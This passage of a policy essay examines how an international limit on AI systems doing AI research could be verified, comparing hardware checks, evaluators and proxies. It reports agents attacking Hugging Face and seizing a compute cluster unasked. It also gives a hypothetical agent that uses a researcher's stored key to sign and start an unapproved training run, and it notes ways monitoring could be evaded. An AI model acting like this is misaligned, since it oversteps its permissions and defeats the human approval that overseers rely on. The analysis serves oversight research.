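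Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. If every state has to agree to each renewal, any one of them can stop everyone's chips, but if one signature is enough, a state can approve its own violations. Petrie and colleagues mention a category of work that the devices would always allow, whatever the parties later decided, which might reassure a country that depends on imported chips. Ordinary business inference would be an obvious candidate for that category, but an unsupervised agent would look just like it.

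### How long would it take to equip the world's chips?

The simplest checks could come quickly. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* selects methods that the United States could put in place in about a year. Location software needs no new chips, and companies could add some taps and sensors to existing data centres. The Oxford estimates given at the start, a year for a few key data centres and one to three more for wider coverage, assume that the leading states want verification urgently.

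How quickly mechanisms built into chips spread depends on how fast owners replace their machines. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, most hardware does not yet offer full chip-level governance, though current chips can already protect a model's weights. Baker and colleagues warn that researchers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies they describe, and call for pilot programmes and contests in which experts try to break them. Cankaya reproduced a small model's output exactly, which is a useful start. This shows that one component works on one model, but not that the whole system would catch a determined cheat.

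Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and every chip made after some date has a guarantee processor. After one year, half of all computing power would be on such chips, and after three years, seven eighths. That would constrain the largest training runs, since a developer limited to old chips would fall further behind each year. But if ten million old chips remained, each as fast as an H100, they could in theory run a hundred million agents with trillion-parameter models. A cap on individual agents would therefore have to wait until the old chips wore out or governments collected them.

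### Ratings for the hardware mechanisms

The ratings are judgements, based on the evidence above, of how each mechanism applies to the test rule. Nobody has yet deployed the systems in the last two rows.

| Mechanism | Missed violations | Excess restriction | Drift | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and location checks | Nearly all: a chip in the right place can run any agent | Low | Low | None needed |
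| Ceiling on computing speed | Nearly all by single agents, fewer by huge fleets | Low at 10^20 FLOP per second, high if much lower | High: smaller models improve | None for one agent, months to gather chips for a huge fleet |
| Slow links between groups | Nearly all: agents need little communication | Moderate: large scientific computations also suffer | High: training methods adapt | None for agents |
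| Joint approval of large training runs | Few large runs, many small ones | Low | High: small runs achieve more each year | Months if unmonitored chips are scarce |
| Guarantee processor that demands signed permits | Some: scripted signatures, old chips, open models | High if every automated job needs a permit | Moderate | Long on sealed chips, minutes on old ones |

Joint approval of training runs scores well because it covers a clause of the test rule that applies to something hardware can detect. A chip can block a run that uses thousands of chips from starting until the signatures arrive, but it cannot distinguish a payment from any other text.

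## Could a limit on AI doing AI research be checked?

Chips can enforce the test rule's clause on training runs better than its other clauses. That clause is also the closest to the limit that AI companies and governments argued about most in the second half of 2026, a limit on using AI systems to develop better ones. Researchers speak of recursive self-improvement when each generation of AI does more of the work of building the next. The economist Noah Smith, who published Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self improvement* on his blog, says the biggest question in the debate is whether to curb this self-improvement.

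### The employees' letter

In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They claimed that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would bring serious risks, and that governments should therefore have the option to slow it down. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, points out in its report on the letter that the request could cover many policies.

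The evidence for the first claim is mixed. In one test on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent in five to seven days, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 percent. But Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in overall AI progress as of August 2026. The Institute for Progress finds that the other two claims rest more on qualitative arguments, though it cannot rule them out.

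*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability. Pacing would limit the result of research, whether people or AIs do it. A limit on AI doing research is different, because a company could comply and still build very capable models with human researchers.

### Amodei's evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific proposal in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons to slow down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take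 over the entire internet.

He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
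3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, and take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei thinks the evaluators are the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports him saying that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

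In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. One option would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that it also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

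The main objection is that the wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would reach the most dangerous stage. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

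The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators as much access as employees have, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Arms inspectors have faced the same conflict between transparency and secrecy, and here it has arisen even though the companies invited the evaluators in.

Other critics doubt that companies intend to slow down. Anthropic had already called in June for a global mechanism loosely modeled on the treaties on intermediate-range missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think the call was genuine. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from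 the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, a model might still do research inside a company for months before any customer sees it.

### Thresholds and redirected resources

The Institute for Progress would start by specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving more customers with existing models, building new applications, or studying how to make further automation safer. The think tank wants the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to work out the thresholds and the plan in advance, but it doesn't argue that present conditions justify shifting resources this way.

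This version would restrict much less than a pause. AI might still improve far faster than it does today, and the think tank also wants to keep the benefits of new medicines and economic growth. Even so, its own staff, Fist, Khan and colleagues, say in their summary *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. People who want a ban will probably find this version too weak.

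Redirection would also be hard to check. Suppose a company crosses a threshold and moves 10,000 chips from automated research to "safety". Its agents then learn to find faults in other agents' code, which makes them better at writing code for the next model. An inspector could confirm that the chips had changed projects, but would have to understand the research to tell whether it still helped the company build the next model.

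### What could stand in for "research done by AI"

AI research consists largely of steps that also occur in ordinary software work, so the parties to a limit would need an observable proxy for it. The Institute for Progress lists figures that companies could publish, such as how they divide their chips between training, experiments and serving customers, and how often people review each kind of task. It proposes them for transparency, but a limit could also apply to some of them.

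One candidate is a limit on the share of computing power used for experiments. A laboratory with 100,000 chips might agree to use at most 20,000 for them. Compute accounting could show roughly whether the declared experiments stay within that limit. But the limit would allow the laboratory to use 15,000 chips for experiments designed entirely by agents, and forbid it to use 30,000 for experiments designed entirely by people. A more precise version would limit the ratio of computing power for AI-designed experiments to that for human-designed ones. An inspector would then have to find out who designed each experiment, which is much the same question as before.

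Another candidate is the computing power used by a company's own agents. The difficulty is that agents need so little. By the earlier estimate, an agent with a trillion active parameters uses 10^14 FLOP per second while it writes. Ten thousand such agents would need

10,000 × 10^14 = 10^18 FLOP per second,

or about 1,000 H100 chips at full speed, one percent of this laboratory's chips. Even if they needed ten times as many in practice, 90 percent would remain for everything else. So a limit of a few percent could still allow thousands of agents to do research day and night. The company could also send their requests through a contractor's customer account, and they would look like ordinary sales.

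Anthropic's waiting period limits when the company may use a model. An inspector could check a strict version, which banned all internal use, fairly easily. She would take a fingerprint of the weights on the last day of training and look for it in the data centre's records over the next 60 days. But companies need that time to test the model for dangerous behaviour, so a total ban would prevent some of the safety work that the pause is for. Anthropic's rule forbids only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. An auditor would have to judge the aim of each task, even though the same work, such as speeding up a program, might help both a customer and the next training run. The company's older models could also carry on with the research during the wait.

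OpenAI suggested in November that companies use the perplexity of their pre-trained models to measure pace, according to thezvi, in *AI #196*. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. A verifier could run a model on a secret text in an isolated room and measure its perplexity without learning how the company had trained it. But the result depends on the choice of text, and it captures little of the effect of post-training, which OpenAI used to make GPT-5 better than a larger model. It also doesn't show whether people or agents made the progress it measures.

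### Letting a company rate its own research

A company could also measure automation directly, by rating each research project and reporting the share that its AI models lead while people only supervise. Similarly, the Institute for Progress asks companies to publish the scale and sophistication of the tasks they delegate to AI. Rating thousands of projects takes time, so a company would probably have its own models rate them.

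The share of work that AI leads measures the activity that worries people more directly than any count of chips. A monthly series would be useful to a regulator who wanted early warning, if the company rated every month in the same way. It would be more useful than the output figures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which says that the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. An increase in code can come from longer programs as well as from more research.

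A rival government would have good reasons to distrust the same number. The company trained the models that make the ratings, chose the definition of "lead" and keeps the records. Without a cap, it has some reason to report a high figure, since automation may impress investors and customers, but under a cap it would want a low one. Outsiders could not tell whether a fall in the index came from a change in the research or in the rating instructions.

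The unit of counting matters too. In an invented laboratory with 100 projects, AI leads 26 and people lead 74:

| How the laboratory counts | Share that AI leads |
|---|---|
| Every project counts equally | 26% |
| By weeks of work, if the AI-led projects take one week and the others four | 8% |
| By weeks of work, if the AI-led projects take four weeks and the others one | 58% |

Each of the three is an honest way to describe some laboratories. A company that had to stay under 25 percent could also split projects, or have a person write the first paragraph of each plan and call that person the leader.

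Some of these problems have technical remedies. The company could hand over fingerprints of its project records, the rating model and the instructions. A trusted facility could then rerun the ratings on a random sample and check that the same model produced the same scores. It could also rate the sample with a model the verifier chose. These checks would make the scores much harder to alter. But the company could still leave a project out of the records, and even without tampering, two models might give different ratings of who led a project in which an agent proposed ten ideas and a researcher picked one.

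### One approved run and one unapproved run

The training-run clause avoids the question of leadership by requiring only that a person approve each run before an AI system starts it. Two hypothetical runs at the same laboratory illustrate how far the available checks can enforce this. In both, a research agent wants to test a new training method on 256 chips for three days. At about 10^15 FLOP per second each, the chips can do at most 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP in that time, which is above the MIRI draft's threshold for advance notice.

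In the permitted case, the agent writes a plan on Friday. A researcher reads it, asks for a smaller data set and signs the corrected version with her electronic key, and the agent starts the run. In the forbidden case, the agent has seen the results by the following Sunday and decides to try a variation. It finds the researcher's key on a server, where she once stored it so that her scripts could run at night. The agent signs the new plan with the key and starts the run while she is asleep.

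| Check | Approved run | Unapproved run |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and location | Chips in the declared building | The same |
| Power meters and network taps | Normal for a training run | The same |
| Compute accounting | Run declared, totals add up | The same, if the software declares every run automatically |
| Replay of a sample | Reproduces the saved weights | The same |
| Sealed processor that demands a signature | Valid signature | Valid signature |
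| Evaluator inside the company | Finds the researcher's comments on the plan | Finds no sign that she opened it, and can ask her |

The first four checks show that a run took place as declared. The signature would separate the two cases if the agent could not reach the key. For example, the researcher could keep the key on a card that works only with her fingerprint, and the sealed processor would then refuse the Sunday run. This would protect against an agent that acts against the company's wishes, as agents did in the July incident when they took over an OpenAI computing cluster and then attacked other organisations. But a company that wants to skip approval can put a script in charge of the key. Only the evaluator, or a member of staff who reports the practice, has much chance of exposing this.

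There may also be too many runs for people to check. If a laboratory uses 50,000 chips for experiments, and a typical experiment takes eight chips for three hours, it can start 50,000 experiments a day. Two thousand researchers would each have to approve 25. Many would approve them without reading the details, as happens with weapons operators and invoice clerks. If one run in a thousand violated the limit, evaluators would have to examine 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of finding a violation. That would take ten evaluators 15 days if each examined 20 runs a day.

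A treaty would probably exempt small runs to keep this manageable. If only runs of 1,000 chips or more needed approval, there would be a few dozen to review at a time, and people could study each plan properly. But agents could do a great deal of research below that limit without approval, including the 256-chip run on Sunday.

### How the proxies compare

These ratings are judgements about how well each proxy captures AI doing AI research. They assume that a company wants to evade the limit.

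| Proxy | Missed violations | Excess restriction | Drift | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power for experiments | Many: agents may design all of them | High: human-led research counts too | High: better experiments teach more per chip | Hours |
| Computing power for internal agents | Many: agents can use customer accounts | Moderate: agents that do the company's accounts count too | High: smaller models improve | Minutes |
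| Share of work that AI leads, rated by the company | Many: the company controls the records and the rater | Low | High: the meaning of "lead" can shift | Minutes |
| Waiting period for new models | Many: older models continue the research | Low at 14 days, higher if the ban covers safety tests | Low | Minutes |
| Human approval of every training run | Some: borrowed keys and careless signatures | High: thousands of routine experiments | Low | Minutes |
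| Pre-training perplexity | Many: it does not measure who did the research | Moderate: human-led progress counts too | High: post-training matters more | Months for a new large model |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026 but did not formalise it then, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still counts the dialogue among the summit's main results. On 20 September, after meeting China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent announced that the two countries had established the dialogue and that the United States had proposed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Days later the White House said that a "Super Intelligence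 Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The summit produced an understanding about military decisions. No written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Neither the aims nor the understanding limits AI research.

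Even incident reporting may provide little information. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The voluntary accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-out. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would require reports on models that companies use only internally if those models have shown that they can "materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI. That wording is close to a legal definition of AI doing AI research. Delo reports that the bill has stalled.

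China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists recursive self-improvement as a risk and calls for developers to check safety during training. But the framework is guidance, according to the technology analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. China's binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but they apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, and they don't give independent evaluators continuing access to laboratories. A Chinese company that used a model only for its own research might therefore have fewer duties than one that sold a chatbot. Delo reports that Beijing has sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models, which gives the government some access but doesn't provide independent evaluation.

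Outside government, researchers from both countries have started to discuss verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by twelve Chinese and Western authors, considers how to turn the aims of an agreement into concrete, checkable claims. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats the three as complementary. Judging by the labels, oversight covers embedded evaluators and inspections, proof covers replayed computations and zero-knowledge proofs, and infrastructure covers chip registers, cable taps and sealed processors.

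The three methods would contribute unequally to checking a limit on AI doing research. Infrastructure could show which chips ran and how hard, and proof could show that a declared training run was genuine. Checking whether a person directed the work would depend almost entirely on oversight, which a rival would find the most intrusive of the three. Shih and colleagues stress that the methods vary in maturity and that both governments and companies would have to take part in further tests. Even so, Chinese and Western authors agreed on this much in public while their governments accused each other's companies and denied the accusations. On 8 September, three US agencies had named six Chinese firms that they said were copying American models' outputs in "malicious campaigns". China called the accusation groundless.

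### What to agree first

Some specialists would begin with ceilings on training computation, as the MIRI draft does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses pre-training thresholds as its example because inspectors can count FLOP, while the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to say what a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe, should contain. Ideally, countries might approve each dangerous project on the basis of such a case. Ceilings are particularly weak against automated research, because it is likely to produce better algorithms. If automated researchers raised the yearly improvement in algorithms from threefold to ninefold, the parties would have to cut the ceiling a hundredfold in about two years instead of four.

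Other specialists want evidence about each workload. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by amodo, proposes a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check without seeing model weights, training data or customer data. A Lawfare writer points to cryptographic methods that let one country prove what code it ran on its private data. These methods would allow more precise limits, so a company could stop a forbidden kind of experiment and keep serving customers. Without better verification, the Institute for Progress says, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or close whole data centres, and pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing".

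By its optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification of AI. It proposes a consortium of government and industry, a pilot data centre that outsiders can fully verify, and a contest. Teams would run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. This seems a good use of money whatever the parties decide later, because most of the methods have never been tested against a determined opponent. But it would not settle which workloads count as AI doing research.

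Warning without limits is the only one of the four approaches on which Washington and Beijing have made progress. Neither side has to give up anything, and each can decide what to disclose. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that the substance would come only after the two sides had built trust. A warning might help if agents escaped and attacked computers in both countries. It would help much less with a laboratory whose automated research was going well, since the company would have no incident to report.

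Amodei would start with evaluators inside companies, who could examine what the other methods miss, including who wrote a research plan and whether anyone read it before signing. The AI Futures Project also suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, and the Institute for Progress thinks domestic enforcement may already be feasible through the threat of legal action, without new technology. The Institute warns that American companies could fall behind Chinese ones under domestic enforcement alone. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) likewise argues that a slowdown by one country alone does not work. An evaluator invited by Anthropic would also do little to reassure Beijing, unless Beijing could trust the evaluator or send its own.

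Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein point to an obstacle besides verification. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), they argue that China will not accept an agreement that fixes it permanently in second place. They therefore think the United States should be ready to use what they call the threat of throttling to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Amodei wants to keep American export controls on chips while the two countries negotiate, which may make a deal harder for Beijing to accept.

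These approaches can be combined, and the most promising combination is probably domestic evaluators plus joint approval of very large training runs by the two countries. Such runs are few, and Harack and colleagues think rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years. The international agreement would then not cover agents running small experiments inside a laboratory. The 1963 test ban, a precedent War on the Rocks cites, similarly left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors to check.
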